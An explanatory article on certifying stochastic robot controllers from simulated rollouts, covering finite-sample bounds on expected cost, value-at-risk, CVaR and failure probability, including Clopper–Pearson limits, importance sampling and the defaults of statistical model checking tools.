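# Certifying stochastic robot controllers from simulation rollouts: finite-sample bounds on cost, tail risk and failure probability

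## From repeated simulated runs to a safety certificate

A robot controller that has to cope with uncertain friction, noisy sensors or people moving nearby performs differently from run to run. Engineers usually run it many times in a simulator and score each run before they trust it on hardware. A family of statistical methods turns those scores into an upper limit on the controller's true average cost, its cost in the worst runs, or its probability of failure, with a stated chance that the limit is wrong. The limit holds for a finite number of runs and doesn't require assuming the shape of the distribution behind the scores.

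The controller under test goes by the name *policy*. It may be a fixed sequence of actions or a rule that maps the robot's current state to an action, and the rule may itself involve chance. One complete simulated run of the policy over a fixed time horizon of T steps is a *rollout*. The simulator draws a random starting state X₀, the policy supplies an action U₀, the simulator draws the next state X₁ from a distribution that depends on both, and the cycle repeats until step T. Each step has a cost, and so does the final state. Their sum is the *trajectory cost*:

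J = c(X₀, U₀) + c(X₁, U₁) + … + final cost of the last state

Each rollout produces a cost, and lower is better. It also produces a second number, the *constraint function* g, which is at most zero when the rollout meets the safety requirement. If the only outcomes are success and failure, a single digit is enough, with 0 for success and 1 for failure.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, start from the observation that a stochastic simulator is, for statistical purposes, a random number generator. The simulator may model contact forces, fluid dynamics and a twenty-joint hand, but each rollout produces one random number, and there are long-established statistical methods for analyzing a list of such numbers.

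An invented dataset will serve as the running example. Someone runs a policy 100 times and records these costs:

| Trajectory cost | Number of rollouts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | success |
| 3 | 8 | success |
| 8 | 2 | failure |

The engineers know in advance, from how they defined the cost, that it can never exceed 10. This limit is the *cost ceiling*. The two failed runs stay in the list with their full cost, because dropping crashed runs or cutting them short at the crash would change the distribution under study.

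### Four ways to summarise the cost

*Expected cost*, E[J], is the average cost over infinitely many rollouts. The sample mean cost of the 100 recorded runs is (90×1 + 8×3 + 2×8)/100 = 1.30.

*Value-at-risk* (VaR) needs the cumulative distribution function, or CDF, which gives for each value y the probability that the cost is at or below y. For a chosen *quantile level* τ between 0 and 1,

VaR(τ) = the smallest y such that CDF(y) ≥ τ.

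The value at risk (VaR) at level τ is the smallest cost that at least a fraction τ of outcomes do not exceed. In the dataset, 90% of runs cost 1, so the empirical VaR at τ = 0.8 is 1. At τ = 0.95 it is 3.

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst 1−τ of outcomes. Formally it averages the VaR over all levels above τ:

CVaR(τ) = 1/(1−τ) × ∫ VaR(γ) dγ, with γ running from τ to 1.

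With τ = 0.8, the worst fifth of the dataset consists of the two runs with cost 8, the eight with cost 3 and ten of the runs with cost 1. Their costs sum to 50, so the empirical CVaR is 50/20 = 2.5. Setting τ = 0 gives the expected cost.

Many texts define CVaR more simply, as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of tail risk measures, offers this as the more intuitive reading. It is correct when the CDF is invertible, with no jumps and no flat stretches. The dataset's CDF has a large jump at 1, which is also the VaR. All 100 costs are at or above 1, so the simpler definition averages all of them and gives 1.30, while the correct CVaR is 2.5. Robot costs often have such jumps, for example from clipping or a fixed penalty for falling over, which is a good reason to keep the integral definition.

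*Failure probability*, q, is the chance that one rollout fails. The observed rate is 2%. Since failure is a 0-or-1 variable, q is also an expected value. Vincent and colleagues treat it separately because the binary case allows much tighter bounds.

The four measures respond very differently to the rare expensive runs in the tail. Suppose the two failures had cost 10 instead of 8:

| Measure, from the 100 runs | Failures cost 8 | Failures cost 10 |
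|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| VaR at τ = 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at τ = 0.95 | 3 | 3 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 2% |

VaR does not change, because it depends only on where the lowest-cost fraction τ of outcomes ends, however high the costs beyond that point are. The failure rate does not change either, because it counts failures without measuring their severity. The mean includes the tail but averages it with 98 lower-cost runs. CVaR gives the tail the most weight. It is never smaller than the mean or the VaR at the same τ, but the mean can be above or below the VaR. In the dataset, the mean is above the VaR at τ = 0.8 and below it at τ = 0.95.

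### Why a sample average certifies nothing

The figures in these tables describe 100 particular runs. The policy's true expected cost may well be higher than 1.30.

A sample average can fall below the expected cost in most batches of rollouts. For example, another invented policy has a cost of 1 in 99.5% of runs and 10 in the rest, so its expected cost is 1.045. The probability that a batch of 100 rollouts contains no run of cost 10 is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, and the sample average is then exactly 1.00. The usual remedy is to add a margin of two or three standard errors, but this doesn't help here because 100 identical costs have a standard deviation of zero, which makes the margin zero too. The average converges to the expected cost as the number of rollouts grows, but convergence alone doesn't bound the error at n = 100.

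Clopper and Pearson observed in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934) that a single estimate is of little use without some measure of its reliability. Vincent and colleagues find that most methods in robotics still lack a finite-sample guarantee. Some assume a known distribution such as the Gaussian, some rely on a large number of rollouts with no formal guarantee, and others prove guarantees that hold only as the number of rollouts goes to infinity.

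### What "with confidence 1−δ" means

An engineer who computes an upper bound B from one batch of rollouts will get a different B from the next batch. The true value (the expected cost, say) stays where it is, because the policy and the simulator have not changed. A valid method satisfies

Pr[true value ≤ B] ≥ 1−δ,

and the probability in this formula concerns B. The *error rate* δ is the allowed fraction of batches, over many repetitions, whose bound comes out below the true value. The *confidence level* is 1−δ.

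The 95% in a finished certificate describes how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated batches of rollouts, not the probability that the true value lies below the particular B computed from one batch. Once that batch is in, B is a definite number and the bound is either right or wrong. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, separated random variables from unknown constants, using the thousandth decimal of π as his example. He did not know that digit, but it was not random. The probability that a constant lies in a given interval is therefore either 0 or 1.

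Vincent and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment. They fixed a policy for each of several robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (a half-cheetah, an ant and a swimmer), with randomness entering only through the starting state. They then computed each bound 1,000 times with δ = 0.2, using a fresh batch of 100 rollouts each time. The bounds varied from batch to batch, while the true value was fixed. For VaR and failure probability, some bounds fell on the wrong side of the true value, which δ permits. For all four measures, at least 80% of the bounds were on the right side, as the theorems require.

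δ and τ are both small-looking fractions that turn up in the same sentence, and people mix them up constantly. Suppose a certificate states, with 99% confidence, that the VaR at τ = 0.95 is at most 6. The 95% is about the robot. Even if the certificate is correct, up to five runs in a hundred may cost more than 6. The 99% is about the batch of rollouts: at most one batch in a hundred would yield a bound that is too low, and in that case more than five runs in a hundred exceed it. Raising τ to 0.99 asks a different and harder question about the robot. Lowering δ to 0.001 keeps the question and demands a safer answer, so the bound goes up (or at best stays where it was) although the target has not moved.

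*A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (Akella, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) uses β for the confidence and ε for the tail fraction 1−τ. The 2024 survey, which shares all three authors, uses β for the tail fraction and calls it a "confidence level". Copying a formula from one paper to the other without converting the symbols will therefore produce an incorrect certificate.

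### What the certificate depends on

The bounds take as input the recorded costs, the number of rollouts n, the error rate δ and, for some measures, τ or the cost ceiling. The formulas do not depend on how the policy was made, the number of joints or the length of the code. Vincent and colleagues list reinforcement learning, optimal control and a large language model acting as task planner as possible sources of the policy, and the same formulas apply to all of them. The simulator may itself be a learned model, or even a physical robot that repeats the task in a laboratory.

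The certificate is a check after design, so the policy has to be finished before the certifying rollouts begin. Runs that the designer used for tuning do not qualify, because the policy depends partly on their outcomes.

Two assumptions carry everything else.

1. **IID rollouts.** The rollouts are independent and identically distributed: each is a fresh draw from the same distribution, with no memory of earlier runs and no drift between them.
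2. **An accurate simulator.** The simulated dynamics match exactly the random dynamics that the robot will meet in use, and the simulator also represents the engineers' uncertainty about starting states and about parameters such as mass or friction.

Meeting the IID assumption is mostly a matter of setting up the simulations carefully. If an engineer forgets to change the random seed, the result is 100 copies of one rollout, and a formula that uses n = 100 gives a meaningless answer. Choosing the distribution to draw from is harder, because the right choice depends on the conditions the robot will face.

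If the rollouts are IID, the bound is valid for the simulated robot. It applies to the real robot only if the simulator is also accurate. Vincent and colleagues concede that neither assumption will ever hold exactly in practice, and they work out how much a given simulator error lowers the confidence and how to enlarge the bounds to compensate. Simulator accuracy seems the more worrying assumption, because running more rollouts does not make the simulator more accurate.

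### Where the methods come from

The statistics are much older than the robotics. Clopper and Pearson showed how to use the number of cases in a random sample to compute limits that contain an unknown proportion in a specified percentage of repeated samples. Statisticians call such limits exact, meaning that the true confidence never drops below the stated level. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that Clopper and Pearson's is still by far the most widely used exact interval and that some regulators insist on exact intervals.

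In the 1940s, statisticians developed limits based on *order statistics*, the recorded values ranked from smallest to largest. They used one of the ranked values as the limit and calculated how often it would exceed a chosen quantile, whatever the distribution. Samuel Wilks published sample sizes for such limits in 1941. Vincent and colleagues date the VaR bound they use to 1945 and say many practitioners seem not to know it.

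Robust control classically seeks a guarantee for the worst case over all values of the uncertain parameters. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which makes exact answers impractical for large systems, and the worst case can also be very pessimistic. In the 1990s several groups proposed drawing the parameters at random instead, and they derived the number of draws needed for a given accuracy and confidence. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008), written by 1998, applied the ranked-observation theory to this approach and removed the theory's requirement that the distribution be continuous. This extension is needed for data with many ties, like the 90 runs at cost 1.

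Computer scientists developed *statistical model checking* to decide whether a random system satisfies a property with at least a given probability. The method, as described in Legay and Delahaye's *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), is to simulate the system a finite number of times, record whether the property held in each run, and apply a hypothesis test. The system only has to be executable, so the method also works for systems that are too hard to analyze numerically. The paper lists three drawbacks that apply equally to robot rollouts: the answer has some probability of being wrong, high accuracy requires a very large number of runs, and every uncertain choice in the system needs a probability attached to it.

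In March 2022, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames recast the verification of robot policies as bounding a VaR. They sample trajectories, score each one for how well it met its specification, and use the worst score as the bound. A month later, *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Burdick and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to a class of risk measures that includes CVaR. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager then put bounds for all four measures into one framework and added tests for safety requirements, a correction for choosing among several policies, and the analysis of simulator error. Their journal version (2024) appeared under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics*.

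They claim novelty mainly for the application. They describe the VaR bound as a classical one that contains the worst-score bound of March 2022 as a special case. They also say that the expected-cost bound is equivalent to an older one by Anderson, the CVaR bound is equivalent to one by Thomas and Learned-Miller, and the failure-probability bound is the counterpart of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit.

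## Bounding the probability of failure

The bound on the failure probability q can be tight because a count of failures has a known distribution. In n IID rollouts that each fail with probability q, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The probability of k or fewer failures is

Bin(k; n, q) = Σ C(n, j) q^j (1−q)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, j) counts the ways to pick j rollouts out of n. Once the rollouts are in, q is the only unknown in this formula.

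### From a count to an upper limit

The engineers of the running example saw 2 failures in 100 rollouts. They can work out how likely such a low count would be under each candidate value of q:

| Candidate q | Probability of 2 or fewer failures in 100 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 67.7% |
| 4% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 11.8% |
| 6% | 5.7% |
| 6.16% | 5.0% |
| 7% | 2.6% |

The probability falls steadily as q rises. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest candidate under which the observed count, or a lower one, still has probability at least δ:

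q̄ = the largest q′ between 0 and 1 with Bin(k; n, q′) ≥ δ.

With δ = 0.05 the engineers get q̄ = 6.16%, about three times the failure rate they observed. With δ = 0.01 they get 8.1%.

The bound q̄ equals the 1−δ quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, which any statistics library can compute. If all n rollouts fail, q̄ is 1. Many packages return a two-sided interval by default, with an error probability of δ/2 at each end. For 2 failures in 100 rollouts, the upper end of that interval is 7.0%, which is valid but looser than a safety certificate needs.

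### Why the bound holds, and why no fixed rule beats it

Let q be the true failure probability, and let k* be the smallest count with Bin(k*; n, q) ≥ δ. Since Bin falls as q rises, q ≤ q̄ holds exactly when Bin(k; n, q) ≥ δ, that is, when the batch contains at least k* failures. The bound is therefore too low only when the batch contains at most k*−1 failures. This has probability Bin(k*−1; n, q), which is below δ because k* is the smallest count to reach δ.

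For example, suppose the policy's true failure probability q is 3% and the engineers run 100 rollouts. The probability of no failures is 4.8%, just under δ = 0.05, and the probability of at most one is 19.5%. So k* is 1, and the bound is wrong only when there are no failures, which gives it an error rate of 4.8%. If q is 4%, the error rate drops to 1.7%. If q is 2.9%, the bound is never wrong, because even a batch with no failures gives a limit of 2.95%. The error rate rises and falls between 0 and δ as q changes, because the number of failures must be a whole number.

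Despite this slack, Vincent and colleagues note that no method can improve on the bound without adding randomness of its own. To see why, suppose a rule gives a limit below q̄ at some count k, and never gives a lower limit for more failures than for fewer. Take any q between that limit and q̄. If the true failure probability is q, every count up to k produces a limit below q, so the rule is wrong with probability at least Bin(k; n, q), which exceeds δ because q is below q̄.

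Randomized methods remove the slack, making the error rate exactly δ for every q above zero. The computer draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1 and counts only the fraction V of the probability of exactly k failures toward δ. After 100 rollouts without a failure, the randomized limit is 1−(δ/V)^(1/100). At δ = 0.05, that is 2.3% if V is 0.5, and the limit is zero whenever V is below 0.05. However, two engineers with identical records would publish different limits, and either could be tempted to draw V again.

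### When no rollout fails

With k = 0 only one term of the sum remains, the probability (1−q)^n that every rollout succeeds. Setting it equal to δ gives

q̄ = 1 − δ^(1/n),

which is 2.95% for 100 clean rollouts at δ = 0.05. Solving for n instead gives the number of failure-free rollouts needed to certify a chosen limit q:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−q).

| Limit on q | Failure-free rollouts, δ = 0.05 | Failure-free rollouts, δ = 0.01 |
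|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

At 95% confidence, q̄ ≈ 3/n, since −ln 0.05 is about 3. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 50% more rollouts, whereas reducing q by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. At ten seconds per rollout, 3 million rollouts take nearly a year on one processor, although they can run in parallel on a cluster.

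Certifying a failure probability of at most 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 rollouts if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. Engineers have to choose the number of rollouts, n, in advance, because extending a batch after seeing a failure changes the error rate.

### Intervals that miss their stated confidence

Most introductory courses teach a different formula, the Wald interval. It treats the observed failure rate as if it followed a bell curve, and its one-sided upper limit is

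k/n + z √( (k/n)(1−k/n)/n ), with z = 1.645 for 95% confidence.

For 2 failures in 100 rollouts, the Wald upper limit is 4.3%. If the policy's true failure probability is slightly above 4.3%, the limit is too low whenever a batch of 100 has two failures or fewer. This happens with probability 19%, nearly four times the stated error rate. After a batch with no failures, the formula gives a limit of zero.

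A larger sample doesn't fix this by itself. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns that for rare events the coverage can fall significantly below the stated level "even for very large sample size". Coverage depends on the expected number of failures, n times q. If a policy fails on average once in a million runs, 37% of batches of a million rollouts contain no failure and give a Wald limit of zero.

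Two popular alternatives improve considerably on the Wald interval. The Wilson interval computes the standard error from the candidate q, not from the observed rate, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when no rollout fails. The Agresti–Coull interval adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the data before applying the Wald formula. Both still rely on the normal approximation. The table compares the one-sided upper limits for 2 failures in 100 rollouts. Its last column gives each method's actual error rate when the true q is just above the limit in that row.

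| Method | Upper limit on q | Actual error rate (5% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 4.30% | 19.1% |
| Wilson | 5.86% | 6.3% |
| Agresti–Coull | 6.15% | 5.05% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.16% | 5.00% |
| Hoeffding | 14.2% | 0.003% |

Agresti–Coull comes very close here, and its misses are modest elsewhere too. For 10 failures in 100, its limit is 16.1%, and the actual error rate at that value of q is 5.6%. That is good enough for a reasonable estimate, but a certificate that promises an error rate needs a stronger guarantee. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain that many common methods reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of q from 0 to 1, including policies that fail half the time, which nobody is trying to certify. They call a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level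 for every q. By that standard they reject Wald, Wilson, Agresti–Coull and two lesser-known relatives, as well as a version of Wilson with a continuity correction, whose coverage is too low at high confidence levels when q is close to 0 or 1.

The Hoeffding bound in the last row has the opposite fault. For 0-or-1 outcomes it coincides with an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959, by which the observed rate falls short of q by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The upper limit is therefore

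k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The Hoeffding bound is valid for every q, but its margin depends only on n and δ. A policy that never fails therefore gets the same margin as one that fails half the time, although its failure count varies far less from batch to batch. To certify a limit of 1% at 95% confidence from rollouts with no failures, Hoeffding requires 14,979 rollouts and Clopper–Pearson requires 299. For a limit of 0.1%, the counts are about 1.5 million and 2,995. The gap widens because the Hoeffding count grows with the inverse square of the limit, while the Clopper–Pearson count grows roughly with the inverse.

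The difference in required runs looks smaller in the comparison that Budde and colleagues report. For a two-sided interval of ±1 percentage point at 95% confidence, Okamoto's inequality requires 18,445 runs and Clopper–Pearson at most 9,701. Clopper–Pearson requires the most runs when the probability is near one half, but robot certification concerns failure probabilities near zero.

### What the checking tools do by default

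Statistical model checking tools have default methods, so an engineer may well get a bound on q without choosing a formula. Budde and colleagues collected the default methods of all the current tools they knew of. As a first check, they computed coverage directly for 50 runs at 90% confidence. The Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of the true probability, while coverage for the Okamoto and Clopper–Pearson intervals never did.

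The tools' defaults for probabilities were as follows. A dash means that the tool did not appear to support the setting.

| Tool | Number of runs fixed in advance | Runs continue until the interval is narrow enough |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| Cosmos | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Chow–Robbins |
| FIG | Wilson | repeated Student's t |
| HYPEG | – | repeated Student's t |
| MODES, previous version | Okamoto (sound) | Chen |
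| MultiVeSta | – | Chow–Robbins |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | normal approximation | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | repeated Clopper–Pearson |

With the number of runs fixed in advance, five of eight tools used a sound method, though three of the five used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. When the number was not fixed in advance, only two of ten tools used a sound method. Chow–Robbins and the "repeated" methods recompute the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, which invalidates the coverage guarantee even for Clopper–Pearson intervals. Chen's method looked sound in the coverage calculations, but nobody has proved that it is sound. It is the default in SMC Storm, whose developers have robotic systems in mind.

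The survey describes software as of around late 2024, and some defaults may have changed since. The group has since applied its own advice to MODES, which uses Clopper–Pearson by default from version 3.1.281.

The advice builds on an earlier survey in *What Are the Odds?*, where Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) found that nearly all the verification literature they reviewed used Hoeffding's inequality. One of the few exceptions was a newer method based on scenario optimization, which they proved to be a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson.

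### An acceptance test for black-box policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the bound to a reinforcement-learning policy that a vendor delivers as a sealed program or a remote service. The buyer can send the policy observations and receive actions but cannot look inside it, so they run it in their own simulator and count failures.

A rollout counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget. The goal condition is needed because a policy that ends every run immediately never breaks a safety rule. The experiments also showed why the safety condition is needed, since one ant-robot policy failed at its task in only 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

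GS and colleagues trained one policy for each combination of three simulated robots (an ant, a car and a point robot) and four algorithms: PPO, TRPO and a "Lagrangian" variant of each that penalizes safety costs during training. They then froze each policy and ran 10,000 fresh rollouts in every test condition. A policy passes if its Clopper–Pearson limit is at most 5%. They split δ across nine noise settings so that all nine limits hold together with 90% confidence.

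Without added noise, two of the twelve policies passed. Both came from the Lagrangian variant of TRPO:

| Robot (TRPO-Lagrangian policy) | Observed failure rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81% | 1.04% | pass |
| Point robot | 2.87% | 3.28% | pass |
| Car | 4.60% | 5.10% | fail |

The car policy failed in fewer than 5% of 10,000 rollouts but was not certified. If the buyer had tested only this one condition and assigned it the whole δ of 0.1, the upper confidence limit on the failure probability would have been about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed.

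Action noise had little effect on the point robot. With Gaussian noise scaled to 10% of the action range, its failure rate was 2.96% and it passed again. Observation noise at half that level raised the failure rate to 38.9%. A buyer with imperfect sensors could not have foreseen this increase from a certificate for the noise-free simulator.

GS and colleagues also calculate how many rollouts a policy needs to pass a single test of the 5% limit at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 105 with two, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. The last case needs so many because its observed failure rate is 4.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 5%. They suggest adding rollouts only while a pass still looks feasible, but that requires a different bound because these counts assume n is fixed in advance.

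Each algorithm was trained only once, so each verdict applies to a single trained network and not to the algorithm. The 5% limit on failure probability is also lenient, since a robot that performs its task a hundred times a day could meet it and still fail five times a day on average.

### Very rare failures

Certifying that the failure probability q is below one in a million is slow with plain rollouts, and estimating such a small q accurately is harder still. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) notes that a confidence interval for a tiny probability is meaningful only if its half-width is small relative to that probability. The standard error of the failure rate observed in n rollouts, as a fraction of q, is √((1−q)/(nq)). For fixed n, this grows without limit as q shrinks, and reducing it to 10% at q = 10⁻⁶ takes 100 million rollouts.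 Two techniques make failures more frequent in the simulations and then correct the estimate for that change.

*Importance sampling* changes the distribution that the simulator draws from. Suppose a delivery robot meets an icy floor in 1 rollout out of 1,000, falls in a tenth of those, and never falls otherwise, so that q is 0.01%. In 1,000 plain rollouts the engineers should expect 0.1 falls. If they force ice in half the rollouts and leave the other half alone, they should expect about 50. Each fall then counts with a weight:

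w = probability of the drawn conditions in normal use / probability under the altered distribution.

Each rollout on ice has a weight of 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts are falls on ice, the weighted estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 0.01%. The expected value of the weighted estimate is exactly q.

*Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) describes the ideal altered distribution, under which every simulated run shows the event and the estimate has zero variance. For the robot, every run would be a fall with a weight of exactly q, so the engineers would already have to know q to use this distribution. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) notes that it is difficult to formally bound the error when the distribution is less than ideal.

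However, the weighted outcomes are no longer 0 or 1. The number of falls still follows a binomial distribution, but its parameter is the probability of a fall in the altered simulator, so Clopper–Pearson does not bound q. If one rare kind of fall had a weight of 500, a single rollout with that fall could greatly raise the estimate, and a batch without one would make the controller look safer than it is.

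Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a finite-sample limit by capping the weights. They draw a fraction a of the rollouts from the altered distribution and the rest from the normal one, as in the icy-floor example with a = 0.5. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1−a). With probability at least 1−δ,

q ≤ m + √( 2v ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)),

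where m is the mean of the weighted outcomes and v is their sample variance. The middle term shrinks when the altered distribution is well chosen, and the last term is the price of the cap.

One test of the method used a car that must brake behind another. A simplified model, which assumed the car brakes at 8 m/s², supplied a set of supposedly safe starting conditions, but the car in the simulation braked at 3 m/s². The gap between the importance-sampling upper limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the gap for the plain binomial limit shrank at a rate close to 1/√n.

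That gain in precision doesn't help much with the million-rollout problem. At δ = 0.05 the last term alone is at least 8.6/n, while the Clopper–Pearson limit after a batch with no failures is 3/n. If the icy-floor rollouts turn out exactly as expected, the weighted limit at n = 1,000 is 1.7%, whereas 1,000 plain rollouts without a fall would certify 0.3%. At a million rollouts both methods give a limit of 0.0118%. Importance sampling gives a tighter limit only beyond that, and at ten million rollouts its limit exceeds the true q by about 2%, compared with 5% for plain rollouts.

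A sharper inequality could narrow this gap but not close it. Suppose the robot also trips over loose cables, which nobody anticipated and which normally appear in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts. The half of the rollouts with forced ice never include a cable, so the engineers see cables half as often as normal, and a batch of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing none. If they had forced ice in every rollout, they would never have seen a cable, and the estimate would have settled on a value that is too low however many rollouts they added. Proving that no such unknown failure exists takes at least as many rollouts with importance sampling as without it. Importance sampling saves rollouts only when engineers can justify, from outside the sample, where the failures are.

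Computing the weights also requires a formula for the probability of each simulator draw. Engineers have one if the randomness lies in starting positions, masses or friction values that they sample themselves. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) observes that realistic test pipelines for autonomous systems rarely provide such a formula.

*Multilevel splitting*, also called importance splitting, keeps the simulator's distribution unchanged and divides the path to failure into stages. For a walking robot, the stages might be increasing angles of tilt, with a fall as the last. The engineers simulate until some runs reach the first angle, save those states, start many new runs from them, and repeat at each stage. The estimate of the failure probability q is the product of the fractions of runs that reach each successive stage. If there are six stages and the chance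 of reaching each one from the stage before is one in ten, q is one in a million, and with 1,000 runs per stage, about 100 reach the next angle or, at the last stage, fall. An ordinary simulation of 6,000 full runs would have a 0.6% chance of containing even one fall.

Engineers must supply or compute an *importance function*, which scores each state by how close it is to failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) presents a way to derive one automatically for models with random timers. The simulator must also stay random after restarting from a saved state. In the MuJoCo experiments of Vincent and colleagues, only the starting state was random, so every copy of a saved state would repeat the same run.

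The guarantee again needs its own proof, because the outcomes of the runs within a stage are not independent. The runs begin from the hundred or so states saved at the stage before, and many of those states share an ancestor. Applying Clopper–Pearson to each of the six stages with δ/6 and multiplying the limits would be valid if the runs at each stage began from fresh, independent draws of the states in which the robot first reaches that stage's angle. A poor importance function adds a risk similar to that of the loose cable. If the robot can go from upright to fallen almost at once, for instance when a foot catches, the saved states will mostly come from slow tilts, and sudden falls may never appear in the batch.

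## Bounding value-at-risk with a ranked list of costs

To bound the failure probability, the engineers set a threshold between success and failure in advance and counted the rollouts that failed. For value-at-risk, they instead choose the fraction τ of runs whose cost must be at or below the threshold, and they want an upper bound on the threshold itself. They can also get this bound by counting rollouts, even though the threshold is unknown.

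The first step is to sort the n recorded costs from smallest to largest. The k-th in the list is the order statistic J(k), so J(1) is the smallest cost and J(n) the largest. One of these recorded costs will serve as the upper limit on VaR(τ). The rule that Vincent and colleagues use is to report J(k), where

k = the smallest whole number with Bin(k−1; n, τ) ≥ 1−δ.

Bin is the binomial sum from the failure bound, with τ in place of the failure probability. In the running example, n is 100. With τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the candidates are:

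| Rank k | Bin(k−1; 100, 0.9) | Cost J(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41.7% | 1 |
| 91 | 54.9% | 3 |
| 95 | 94.2% | 3 |
| 96 | 97.6% | 3 |
| 99 | 99.97% | 8 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 8 |

Rank 96 is the lowest rank that reaches 95% confidence, so the upper limit on the VaR is the 96th-smallest cost, which is 3. The engineers can state with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the policy's runs cost 3 or less. The empirical VaR is J(90), which is 1, but the 90th-smallest of 100 costs is guaranteed to be at least the true VaR in only 41.7% of batches.

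### Why the ranked cost is a valid limit

Let v be the true VaR(τ). The limit J(k) is too low only if at least k of the n costs are strictly below v, so the proof depends on the probability p that a single rollout costs less than v. By definition, v is the smallest cost at which the CDF reaches τ. The CDF is therefore below τ at every cost below v, so p is at most τ.

The number of rollouts that cost less than v is binomial, with n trials and probability p. Since the binomial sum falls as the probability rises,

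Pr[J(k) ≥ v] = Bin(k−1; n, p) ≥ Bin(k−1; n, τ) ≥ 1−δ.

If the cost distribution is continuous, p equals τ and the first inequality is an equality. With discrete costs, ties can make p smaller than τ, and the limit is then less likely to be too low. Suppose the policy costs 1 in 88% of runs, 3 in 10% and 8 in 2%, so that its true VaR at τ = 0.9 is 3. The limit J(96) is too low only when at least 96 of 100 rollouts cost 1, which happens in 0.5% of batches, compared with 2.4% for a continuous distribution. If the policy costs 1 in at least 90% of runs, the VaR is also 1, and the limit is never too low because no run costs less than 1.

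No lower rank gives a valid bound for every distribution. With continuous costs, J(95) is below the true VaR in 5.8% of batches, which exceeds δ. Vincent and colleagues therefore call their bound unimprovable among bounds that always report the same rank.

### How many rollouts it takes

The highest available rank is n. The largest cost is below the VaR only if all n rollouts are, which has probability at most τⁿ. A limit therefore exists only if τⁿ ≤ δ, or

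n ≥ ln δ / ln τ.

For τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05 this gives 28.4, so the minimum is 29 rollouts. With 28, even the largest cost is guaranteed to bound the value-at-risk with only 94.8% confidence. The minimum rises to 59 rollouts for τ = 0.95 and 299 for τ = 0.99, which is also how many failure-free rollouts are needed to certify a failure probability of at most 1%. The 2024 survey by Akella and colleagues gives 1−10⁻⁴ to 1−10⁻⁹ as examples of the probabilities to which industry must verify products such as autonomous cars and flight software. At 95% confidence, those levels require about 30,000 to 3 billion rollouts.

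Beyond the minimum, extra rollouts bring the limit closer to the true quantile. For τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the ranks are:

| Rollouts | Rank of the limit | Share of recorded costs ranked above it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 0% |
| 100 | 96 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 916 | 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,050 | 9.5% |

Many papers instead bound the VaR using a confidence band around the whole observed CDF, but at these settings that method would give no bound from 100 rollouts.

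### What the limit ignores

Like the VaR itself, the limit doesn't depend on how high the costs above its rank are, so the engineers don't need a cost ceiling. Limits on the expected cost or the CVaR require some advance knowledge of the tail, because a rare, high-cost outcome can raise both measures by any amount without appearing in the batch. For example, a 0.1% chance of a cost of one million adds about 1,000 to the expected cost and hardly changes the VaR at τ = 0.9, but about 90% of batches of 100 rollouts would not include that outcome.

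This is also the main weakness of a VaR certificate. A limit of 3 at τ = 0.9 does little to show that a controller is safe if the remaining tenth of runs can include collisions with people.

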